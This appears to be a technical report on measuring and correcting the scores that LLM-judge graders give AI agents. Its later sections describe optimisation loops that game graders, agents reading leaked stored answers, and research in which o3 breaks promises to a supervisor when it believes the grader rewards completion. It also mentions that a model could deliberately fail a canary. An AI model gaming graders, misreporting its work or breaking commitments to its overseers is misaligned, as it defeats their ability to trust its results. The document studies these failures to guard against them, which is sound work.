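When a system mixes methods, its parts can offer different levels of certainty. A proof checker can establish with certainty that a theorem follows, but if a model wrote the theorem's statement, nothing guarantees that it is the right theorem. Yin also built a system in which a model split maths problems into parts, a program verified them and the model combined the results. The program had passed all 42 of its own tests. The system solved 16, 15 and 13 of 20 problems in three runs, while the same model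 working alone solved all 20 each time. The faults included wrong subproblems passed to the program and final answers that the program never checked.

An L2 method can be more accurate than an L3 one, because the levels don't measure how often a verdict is right. They are also hard to apply consistently. Yin's classifications agreed with those of a model given the same instructions with a kappa of only 0.43 to 0.55, and no independent people have tried applying the levels.

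In the flight grader, comparing the whole database before and after the episode catches every changed record, but it doesn't cover an email the agent sent to the hotel. The verdict on consent rests on a model's reading, so it is L0 even if code has confirmed every quotation. Yin separates evidence that someone authorised an action from evidence that the action took effect and evidence that the result is correct. The transaction row proves that the refund took effect. Only the conversation shows whether the traveller authorised it, so a pass on the whole episode is no more certain than the judge's finding that she agreed.

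## Testing the grader and correcting the reported score

Comparing a grader's verdicts with human labels on the same episodes shows what share of bad episodes it passes and what share of good ones it fails. Evaluators can use these two rates to correct the reported score.

### Labelling a sample from every verdict pattern

Suppose the flight grader has graded 1,000 episodes. The code and the judge each pass or fail an episode, which gives four verdict patterns, and the grader passes it only if both do. A random sample of 200 would include only about 16 episodes that both had failed, too few to learn much about that pattern. The airline therefore draws 50 episodes at random from each pattern.

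The labellers apply the acceptance contract to the transcript, the tool calls and the database rows. They don't see the verdicts or the agent's name, because either could influence them. Two people label each episode separately, then settle any disagreements and keep a record of their original labels. In this invented example, they find 50 good episodes.

| Code | Judge | Episodes | Labelled | Found good | Estimated good | Estimated bad |
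|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | 700 | 50 | 37 | 518 | 182 |
| Pass | Fail | 100 | 50 | 6 | 12 | 88 |
| Fail | Pass | 120 | 50 | 5 | 12 | 108 |
| Fail | Fail | 80 | 50 | 2 | 3 | 77 |
| **Total** | | **1,000** | **200** | **50** | **545** | **455** |

The last two columns scale the sample counts up to the full population. In the first row, 37 of 50 labelled episodes are good, so about 74% of the 700, or 518, should be good. The grader passes about 518 of 545 good episodes, or 95%, and 182 of 455 bad ones, a *false-pass rate* of 40%.

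The sample would be badly misleading without the weights. Only a quarter of the labelled episodes are good, and the grader passed 13 of the 150 bad ones, an unweighted false-pass rate of 9%.

Im's 39.9% false-pass figure is not comparable to the flight grader's 40%, because the two have different denominators. Im reports false passes as a share of all episodes, and only 43.2% of those episodes were bad, so the judge passed about 92% of the bad ones.

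Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026) also sampled by verdict in *ScopeBench*. Their judge decides whether an agent hired to test a system's security went beyond what the client had permitted. To audit the judge, they drew 50 runs it had flagged and 50 it had cleared, then weighted the results to represent the full set. All 36 violations they found were among the flagged runs, so the judge's only errors were false alarms. However, finding no violations in 50 cleared runs is still compatible with violations in up to about 7% of all cleared runs.

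Human labels contain errors too. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), nine graduate students labelled runs by phone agents as successes or failures, and pairs of them agreed 88.4% of the time. A judge model that agrees with one labeller about that often may be doing as well as another person would.

### How good agreement can hide false passes

Im's judge almost always repeated its verdict when it graded the same episode again, but it still passed most of the bad episodes, so consistency is no evidence that a judge catches them.

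Overall agreement can also mislead, because it depends on the share of episodes that are good. In the first example of a judge and a supervisor, the two agreed on 90 of 100 episodes, yet the judge passed eight of the ten bad ones. If the same judge graded an agent that got only half its episodes right, and its error rates stayed the same, it would agree with the supervisor 59% of the time, because more of the episodes would be bad and the judge passes most bad episodes.

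High agreement with human labels doesn't make comparisons between agents reliable either. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated studies in which two systems were equally good but the judge was biased. A standard test should find a difference in about 5% of such studies. With one judge whose kappa against human labels was 0.81, it found one in about 37%.

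### Planted faults

Because real bad episodes can be rare and labellers can overlook defects, a tester can also test a grader by planting one fault in a good episode. For the flight task, the tester could move the traveller's approval so that it comes after the rebooking. The tester then knows exactly what is wrong, and the original episode serves as a control.

The control is needed because a judge may flag the faulty copy for reasons unrelated to the fault. Mohammadi showed this in *trajectory-judge*, which uses a simulated customer support desk that handles refunds. A script produced 100 correct runs, and a program made 300 faulty ones by changing one step or the closing reply. Four of the six kinds of fault left the reply unchanged. A judge that was given only the customer's request and the reply still flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, although neither text could reveal them.

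The judge flagged them because it flagged many runs, including clean ones. For instance, it objected to 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds, but to none of 50 correct escalations to a person in three of the other scenarios. Its detection rate for a fault therefore depended on the kind of request the fault was planted in. When Mohammadi reran the judge two months later on newer software, the detection rates fell to between 20% and 26%, and the judge was still not really detecting the faults.

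*Paired discrimination* removes this effect. It is the share of faulty runs that the judge flags minus the share of their clean originals that it flags. Suppose a tester plants a consent fault in ten good flight episodes and gives all 20 to two judges:

| | Faulty copies flagged | Clean originals flagged | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1 |
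| Judge B | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.6 − 0.0 = 0.6 |

Judge A catches more faults than Judge B but barely distinguishes faulty episodes from clean ones, so Judge B is far more useful even though it misses four faults. In Mohammadi's test, the judge that was given only the replies scored zero on all four kinds of hidden fault. The same model scored 1.0 when it was given every step and instructions to check each one. A smaller model with those instructions flagged 397 of the 400 runs, so it caught 99% of the faults but did not distinguish faulty runs from clean ones.

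Results should be broken down by kind of fault, and even by wording. Mohammadi planted false promises by adding one of four invented sentences to the reply. The judge that checked every step caught one sentence all eight times it appeared, but caught the other three only once in a total of 42 attempts.

Planted faults are poor evidence of how well a judge will catch real ones. Mohammadi also had a model handle 60 requests, and in 13 of them it stopped too early, a mistake the coded checks could detect. The judge that checked every step caught six of these 13, compared with 44 of the 50 early stops that Mohammadi had planted. The sample is small, and the same model was both agent and judge, but the real failures also differed from the planted ones. In the seven that the judge missed, the agent had looked up the order and then given a reply that sounded like a resolution. The program that planted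 the faults never produced such replies. Planted faults can show that a judge misses a kind of error, but the error rates used to correct a score should come from real episodes.

### Deriving the corrected pass rate

Let θ be the true pass rate, s the grader's pass rate on good episodes and f its false-pass rate. The observed pass rate p consists of good episodes that passed and bad episodes that passed:

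p = sθ + f(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the *Rogan–Gladen correction*, which its authors published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

θ = (p − f) / (s − f)

For the flight grader, p is 70%, s is 95% and f is 40%, so θ is 0.30 / 0.55, or about 55%. The airline would have overstated its agent's success by 15 percentage points.

The weighted sample had already given this answer for the 1,000 episodes, so the formula is more useful for later batches. If the error rates haven't changed and the grader passes 75% of the next 5,000 episodes, the corrected rate is 0.35 / 0.55, or about 64%, without any new labels.

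*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the correction to judge models and points out that the raw score can be too high or too low. With the flight grader's error rates, the raw score is too high for any agent whose true pass rate is below 89% and too low for any agent above that. The gap between two agents' raw scores is the true gap multiplied by s − f, so a real lead of 10 points shows up as 5.5.

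The difference s − f is called *Youden's J*. It measures how much more often the grader rejects bad episodes than good ones. Paired discrimination would measure the same thing if the planted faults resembled real ones.

### Few labels, wide intervals

The corrected score is sensitive to the false-pass rate, f. An f of 40% estimated from 50 labelled bad episodes has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. If f were one standard error lower, at 33%, the true pass rate would be about 60%, and if it were one standard error higher, at 47%, the true pass rate would be about 48%.

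Lee and colleagues give a formula for the variance of the corrected score, which also takes the other sources of error into account:

Var(θ) = [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² s(1 − s)/m₁ ] / (s − f)²

Here n is the number of graded episodes without labels, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of labelled bad and good ones. With 1,000 graded episodes and 50 labels of each kind, the 95% interval is about 55% ± 14 points. Grading a million more episodes would narrow it only to ± 13 points, because the uncertainty comes mostly from the labels. Using four times as many labels instead would narrow it to ± 8 points.

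Lee and colleagues also suggest labelling a small pilot set to decide how to divide the remaining labels between good and bad episodes. For the flight grader, the best division of 100 labels would be about 65 bad episodes and 35 good ones, but this would narrow the interval by only half a point.

How the labels are divided matters more in the sample drawn by verdict pattern. That sample gives an estimate of 54.5%, with an interval of about ± 9 points. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the 700 episodes that the code and the judge both passed. Assigning 140 of the 200 labels to those episodes and 20 to each of the other patterns would narrow the interval to about ± 6 points.

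The choice of judge is another source of error. According to *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), disagreement between judges adds uncertainty that more test items cannot remove. An interval from a single judge omits this uncertainty unless the score is corrected with human labels.

### When the correction fails

If a grader never flags anything, as happened with the food-ordering gate, s and f are both 100% and the formula becomes 0 / 0. No other formula would help, because the grader gives good and bad episodes the same verdict. The correction is also unreliable when a grader flags very little. Im's judge passed about 97% of good episodes and 92% of bad ones, so a change of one point in its observed pass rate would move the corrected rate by about 22 points.

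The correction can also fail when the grader's error rates differ between agents. Suppose two agents both succeed 55% of the time, but the second agent's mistakes are harder to spot, so the grader passes 50% of its failed episodes, compared with 40% of the first agent's. The second agent's observed pass rate is then about 75%. Correcting it with the first agent's false-pass rate gives 63%, so the second agent appears to be eight points better when the two are equal.

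Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a worse case with real data. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 on biology exam questions, but the judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both scores with one shared set of error rates put it 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded any lead for Gemma. The judge had a Youden's J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's, so the shared rates described neither model well. The study used exam answers rather than agent episodes, but agents also differ in the mistakes they make, and a grader's false-pass rate depends on the kind of mistake.

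A reported score can also be wrong because the grader didn't run on every episode. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) examines two scaffolds on Princeton HAL's τ-bench airline leaderboard. The grader ran in 98% of one scaffold's episodes but only 51% of the other's. Many of the second scaffold's episodes ended in a way that didn't trigger the grader, so the benchmark recorded solved tasks as failures. When every episode was graded, the second scaffold's accuracy on 41 tasks rose from 30% to 43%. Most of the gain came from tasks where the right outcome was to leave the database unchanged, and an agent that does nothing also passes those tasks. Regrading made the comparison fairer, but it doesn't show that the agent handled those requests well.

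### Combining a few labels with many verdicts

*Prediction-powered inference* is an alternative to the Rogan–Gladen correction. It starts from the human labels and uses the grader's verdicts to make the estimate more precise:

estimate = H + λ(G_rest − G_labelled)

H is the pass rate according to the labellers, G_labelled is the grader's pass rate on the same episodes, and G_rest is its pass rate on the others. Suppose people label 200 randomly chosen episodes and pass 55.5% of them, while the grader passes 71% of those and 70% of the rest. The labelled sample seems slightly easier than the rest. The basic version of the method sets λ = 1, so the estimate H + λ(G_rest − G_labelled) is 55.5 + (70 − 71), or 54.5%. A refined version, PPI++, chooses λ from the data. If the grader is poor, λ falls towards 0 and the estimate comes to rely on the human labels alone, whereas the Rogan–Gladen formula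 would divide by a number close to zero.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that prediction-powered inference gives more precise estimates than Rogan–Gladen when the labelled episodes are a random sample of those being scored. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen because it stays unbiased when the share of good episodes differs between the labelled and scored sets, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. Fiedler's results suggest that these error rates often differ when the labels come from another model. Labelling a random sample of each agent's own episodes and using PPI++ is therefore safer, though it costs more.

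Even PPI++ can't fully correct for a poor judge. In Fiedler's biology example, it correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated the lead at 14.9 points, with an interval that excluded the true lead of 4.8.

### How many labels a judge can save

Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, studied comparisons between machine translation systems. The share of human labels that an automatic metric saves is roughly ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the metric's score differences and the human ones. For the pass rate of a single agent, ρ is the correlation between the verdicts and the labels. Arawjo gives a formula for the number of labels that the combined data is worth:

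N_eff = N_lab / (1 − ρ²(1 − N_lab/N))

N_lab is the number of labelled episodes and N is the total. The flight grader's verdicts have a correlation of about 0.60 with the labels, so ρ² is about 0.36. With 200 labels among 1,000 graded episodes, the estimate is as precise as one from 280 labels without the grader. With unlimited graded episodes, the same 200 labels would be as precise as about 310. For Im's judge, ρ² is about 0.01, so using it would barely reduce the number of labels needed.

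Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and considers a judge below 0.2 not worth using. The flight grader falls just short of 0.4. Arawjo also advises labelling at least 30 episodes for each agent or setting, which may be enough to run the method but is far too few for a narrow interval on a pass rate. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes software that calculates how many labels a study needs to detect a difference of a given size.

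The benefit can be larger when a judge's bias favours one side of a comparison. In an example Arawjo built from synthetic data, a developer instructs an AI system to write more plainly, which also makes its text shorter. The judge favours long answers and scores the two versions almost equally, with the new one 0.08 points lower out of 25. After correction with 15 human labels for each version, the new version is 1.43 points ahead, with an interval of 0.53 to 2.32. The judge's agreement with the labels looked excellent, so checking agreement alone would not have revealed the bias.

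The standard version of these methods requires a random sample of episodes to label, and a sample drawn by verdict needs weights. If the team picks the next episodes to label based on the results so far, it needs one of the extensions that *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) reviews. The labelled episodes also have to be separate from those used to improve the judge's prompt. Otherwise the prompt will fit the labelled episodes, and the measured error rates will be too low.

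### What to report

Only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers in a survey cited by Arawjo reported any statistics at all. Fiedler and Arawjo both provide checklists for studies that use judge models. Adapted to a layered grader, a report on the invented flight agent might contain the following:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 70% (700 of 1,000 episodes) |
| Corrected score | 54.5%, 95% interval 46% to 63% |
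| Pass rate on good episodes | 95%, interval 92% to 98% |
| False-pass rate | 40%, interval roughly 28% to 51% |
| Correction method | Weighted sample of this agent's own episodes |
| Human labels | 200, with 50 drawn at random from each verdict pattern; two labellers, who didn't see the verdicts; their agreement before discussion |
| Code | Version of the checks and of the acceptance contract |
| Judge | Exact model version, full prompt, settings and date of the run |
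| Missing verdicts | Number of episodes that crashed or stayed undecided, and how the score counts them |
| What the intervals cover | The choice of episodes to label, but not the choice of tasks |

The report should include the raw score because readers may want to apply a different correction. If there are enough labels, it should also give the error rates for each kind of defect.

Comparing two agents requires the grader's error rates for each agent, along with the difference in Youden's J and its interval. If J clearly differs between the agents, one set of error rates can't correct both scores. If J is close to zero for either agent, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than choosing whichever method gives the most favourable result.

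## Keeping scores meaningful when agents are optimised for them

A grader with known error rates can give a fair estimate of one agent's pass rate. But developers often use the same grader repeatedly to choose between prompts or train a model, and they keep the versions that score highest. A version can score highest because it does the job better or because it benefits more from the grader's mistakes.

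### How selection finds a grader's errors

Some of that benefit is luck. Suppose the airline writes 20 equally good prompts for its flight agent and grades each on its own random sample of 100 episodes. If the grader passes 70% of episodes in the long run, the best of the 20 prompts will typically score about 78%. Grading the winner again on fresh episodes corrects for this luck, because its score will tend to fall back to about 70%.

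Fresh episodes don't help if the grader makes the same mistake every time. The flight grader passes 95% of good episodes and 40% of bad ones, so an agent that succeeds 55% of the time scores about 70%. Suppose a new prompt makes the agent sound more certain, and it now succeeds only 50% of the time but the grader passes 60% of its bad episodes. Its score rises to 0.95 × 0.50 + 0.60 × 0.50, or 77.5%, so the airline would adopt the worse prompt however many episodes it graded. Correcting both scores with the old error rates wouldn't prevent this, because those rates don't apply to the new prompt.

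### Ten evaluation suites and four kinds of failure

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports on several months of running automatic prompt optimisation loops in production on ten evaluation suites. In each loop, a model rewrites a prompt, a grader scores the results, and software keeps the change if the score is good enough. Most of the loops improved an agent's prompt, and one improved a judge's.

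| Suites | Cases | How the grader works |
|---|---|---|
| Contract redlining and commercial contract analysis | 100 and 47 | A judge compares free-form output with a written assertion |
| Seven compliance checks, such as co-employment risk | 9 to 19 each | Separate scores for the classification, the quoted text and the reasoning |
| Code quality | 54 repositories | Distance from reference scores on a scale of 1 to 5 |

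Wahi sorts the failures into four classes and counts eleven in all, although the paper describes twelve.

| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| Judge bias | A judge gave 4 out of 5 to code that silently discarded every error, and praised its error handling as defensive |
| Faults in the scoring software | An agent returned correct answers as a list, and the scoring script crashed because it expected another structure |
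| Wrong reference answers | A case required the agent to report a full stop as a fatal contract violation |
| *Reward hacking*, or raising the score without doing the job better | The optimiser made the agent fill its explanations with the judge's favourite terms, which raised the pass rate for reasoning from 23.1% to 80.0% but didn't help it find defects |

### The prompt that lost its rubric

The most instructive failure came from an early prototype of the loop that tuned the code-quality judge. The optimiser was meant to reduce the average difference between the judge's scores and the reference scores, which was 0.96 points.

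One of its proposals replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. Without a rubric, the judge wrote loose prose with none of the expected scores. The parser, which extracts scores from the judge's reply, silently filled in a 3 for every quality. The measured error fell to 0.92, and the loop adopted the empty prompt. Wahi's team found out only when a person audited the result.

An invented example with five repositories shows how this can happen.

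| | Scores | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2, 2, 3, 4, 4 | – |
| Judge with its rubric | 4, 3, 4, 5, 4 | 1.0 |
| Parser's default | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 0.8 |
| Judge's scores minus one | 3, 2, 3, 4, 3 | 0.4 |

The judge's scores are too high, but they carry some information about the code, and subtracting a point from each would make them fairly accurate. The default scores carry no information about the code, and their error is lower only because 3 is near the middle of the experts' scores. Cohen's kappa would have revealed the problem, because it is 0 for a grader that always gives the same score. A safer parser would record that the verdict is missing and stop the loop.

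### A wrong label and a perfect score

In another case, a program converted reviewers' comments on contracts into labels. If it didn't find a particular piece of text, it recorded that the clause broke no rule, even when the reviewer's comment described a violation. It therefore labelled one contract "compliant" although the contract lacked mandatory tax clauses.

The agent correctly flagged the missing clauses, but the label was wrong, so the grader counted this as a false alarm. The optimiser then tried to fix the agent's correct behaviour by deleting the tax rules from the agent's prompt. The wrong label would have produced one wrong verdict in a single evaluation, but in the optimisation loop it made the agent worse on every contract with the same problem.

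Wahi also found that agents in early runs could reach stored answers from previous evaluations. On the contract-analysis suite, the agent passed all 47 cases with this access and 68.1% after Wahi removed it. The leak affected six suites. Scores on all six were 100% with access and between 35.3% and 88.9% without it, so the inflated scores did not show which tasks the agent was bad at.

The faulty case about the full stop exposed the leak. An agent reading the contract honestly would not call that full stop a fatal violation, so an agent that gave this answer must have seen it somewhere.

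### Guardrails in PROCTOR

Wahi's current system, PROCTOR, divides the work among four components. A Critic diagnoses failures, an Optimizer drafts a change to the prompt, and a Teacher reviews the draft. An Orchestrator, the only component with tools, runs the tests and applies approved changes.

| Guardrail | How it works | What it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated runs | The agent has no access to files from earlier evaluations | Copying stored answers |
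| Separate roles | The model that drafts a change can't approve or apply it | Approval of changes that merely flatter the grader |
| Checks that outrank the judge | Code rejects changes that are too large, break the output format or tell the agent to fetch outside information | Broken prompts that a judge finds persuasive |
| Held-out cases | The models that propose and review changes never see some of the cases | Memorising the test |
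| Impossible cases | No honest agent can give the stored answer | Leaks that nobody has noticed |

A change must pass both the coded checks and the Teacher's review. The Orchestrator then runs the training cases again and keeps the change only if the pass rate hasn't fallen.

Over about 50 rounds, Wahi counts 13 rejections or reversals. Six were changes that the Teacher had approved but that lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Three other changes told the agent to read files or run commands, and two added too many examples. The last two were the prompt without a rubric and a pass on the impossible case. Wahi says elsewhere that only a human audit caught the prompt without a rubric, so the total overstates how much the automatic checks achieved.

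The coded checks use almost no compute. In one run on the 100-case suite, the models that diagnosed, drafted and reviewed the change used about 15,000 tokens, and the evaluation used about 45 million.

### Held-out cases and impossible cases

PROCTOR splits a suite once, before optimisation begins, to set aside held-out cases. After each round, the Orchestrator sees the pass rate on them but not which ones failed. It uses the rate as a warning rather than a target, because choosing prompts by their held-out scores would optimise them for those cases too.

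On the largest suite, one optimisation run raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on the 19 held-out ones. The held-out gain is weak evidence that the improvement carries over to new cases, because 10.5 points is only two cases and Wahi says that rerunning an unchanged suite could move the result by one case. Wahi still regards it as real evidence. PROCTOR doesn't hold out any cases from the seven compliance suites, because each has fewer than 20.

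A holdout labelled by the same method also shares that method's errors. If the program that mislabelled the tax contract had labelled the held-out cases too, deleting the tax rules could have raised both scores.

After the full-stop case exposed the leak, Wahi began planting impossible cases on purpose, which Wahi calls *canaries*. For the flight task, the airline could add a case whose stored answer contains a random reference number that appears nowhere in the agent's records. An agent that produces the number has almost certainly seen the answer. The airline should grade this case with code, since a lenient judge might pass a wrong answer, and leave it out of the reported score. It should also hide the case from the optimiser, which might otherwise write a rule to pass it. A trial run with an agent that does nothing complements the canary by detecting tasks that are too easy to pass.

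### What PROCTOR leaves unsolved

The Teacher is itself a judge model, and the Optimizer writes drafts to pass its review. When the Teacher rejects a draft, the Optimizer gets up to three attempts and keeps the earlier objections. A draft that passes on the third attempt may be better, or it may just suit this Teacher. Wahi limits the number of attempts but acknowledges that this only reduces the problem.

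Code can't replace the Teacher, because some of the Teacher's decisions depend on where a rule came from. A limit on contract length is legitimate if it comes from a professional standard, but an identically worded limit is overfitting if the optimiser inferred it from three failed test cases.

Running the suite again doesn't fully solve the problem either. Wahi calls this re-evaluation the ground truth for deciding whether to keep a change, but it uses the same labels and, for many cases, a judge. A change that fills the agent's explanations with terms the judge rewards would raise the pass rate and stay in the prompt unless the Teacher rejected it.

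The coded checks catch only what someone thought to list, and an agent that recognised a canary could fail it deliberately. Several judge biases also remain. In one case, an agent correctly flagged an illegal 36-month contract term, but the judge failed it for not flagging a stray semicolon. Wahi lists this kind of error as unsolved and proposes a judge of four models with opposing roles, but hasn't tested it.

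Wahi rewrote the judge's rubric over four rounds, adding stricter definitions, limits on scores and verification steps, but the judge's exact agreement with the reference scores never exceeded the original 46.3%. Asking the judge for its reasons before the score then raised agreement to 51.9%, or 28 of 54 repositories instead of 25. The change is free and worth trying, but a gain of three repositories in a single run is weak evidence that it helps.

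A model also produced some of the reference scores. Senior engineers scored 15 of the 54 repositories, and a model tuned to match them scored the other 39. One of Wahi's examples of overfitting is a judge prompt tuned on 15 repositories. It agreed with the human scores 80% of the time on those repositories, but with the reference scores only 51.9% of the time on all 54. Some of that drop may come from the use of model-produced scores rather than from overfitting.

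The report is one practitioner's account of an internal system that others can't inspect, and all the models belong to one family. It doesn't compare results with and without each guardrail, so it can't show which ones are necessary. It is good evidence that these failures occur, but not of how often they do.

### Do models learn to please their graders?

An optimiser that rewrites prompts can exploit a grader by trial and error. In *reinforcement learning*, a grader scores a model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This training might go further and produce a model that tries to work out what its grader rewards.

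*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adapts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. This differs from reward hacking, since a model can learn to skip difficult tests without representing the grader. A reward-seeking model can also behave perfectly as long as the grader rewards good behaviour, so an ordinary benchmark score can't reveal reward-seeking.

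The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, instead changed what the model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of a model on invented articles and papers. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and the users preferred another. In the other copy's documents, the preferences were reversed. Both copies then did the same coding tasks. Their summary, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), gives the measure as

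grader gap = rate of style A when the grader prefers A − rate of style A when the grader prefers B

The gap is positive if the model follows the grader's preferences, negative if it follows the users' and near zero if it follows neither. The researchers avoided stating the preferences in the prompt because a capable model may recognise that as a test. In one case where they were stated, GPT-5.5 recognised the test and wrote the code in the users' style.

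The method was applied to several versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the average gap in the grader's favour tended to rise as training went on. Gaps between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less, so the model wasn't just becoming more obedient to everyone.

In another test, about honesty, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found it needed the tool to finish its task. The documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, or the reverse.

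| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version already broke promises about as often before reading the documents, so the 87% doesn't mean that the documents taught it to. The large change was that it kept its promise far more often when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty.

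Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on models with known habits. On one coding style, the gap was 33 points for gpt-oss-120b, an open model, and 86 points for a version that other researchers had trained to reward-hack. A similarly trained version of Kimi K2.5 changed much less, which matched those researchers' view that it had learned the habit less thoroughly.

The o3 results come from a single training run and don't describe the released model, which also had safety training. The rise also varied between evaluations. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find it. This was one person's project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the o3 results, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always increase reward-seeking.

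Reward-seeking is harder to address in a benchmark than an error in the grader. A flight agent that asked for consent only when it expected a grader to check would pass the consent criterion every time, even on held-out cases and with a perfect grader. Højmark and colleagues therefore recommend testing for reward-seeking during training, not only after release.

### Why reward-seeking might spread

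Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, examines why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It introduces *Trait Selection Decomposition*, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures behind these changes. Apollo Research argues that developers have to identify the pressures that make misaligned traits more common to address the cause.

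Variety in the training tasks may be one such pressure, making reward-seeking more likely to emerge. This hypothesis comes from *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the environments are varied enough.

Simple arithmetic shows how this could happen. Suppose a model trains on 10,000 episodes in one environment, where a trick that works only there earns a high score. Training can reinforce that trick up to 10,000 times. If the episodes are instead spread evenly over 100 environments, each with its own trick, training can reinforce each trick at most 100 times. But working out what the grader rewards could still earn a high score in all 10,000 episodes.

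If the hypothesis holds, it complicates the usual remedy for a learned shortcut, which is to add training tasks where the shortcut fails. For example, training on several airlines' booking systems would discourage a trick that works in only one of them. But Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that correctly predicts what each grader rewards would score well on the new tasks too, so adding them would not discourage reward-seeking.
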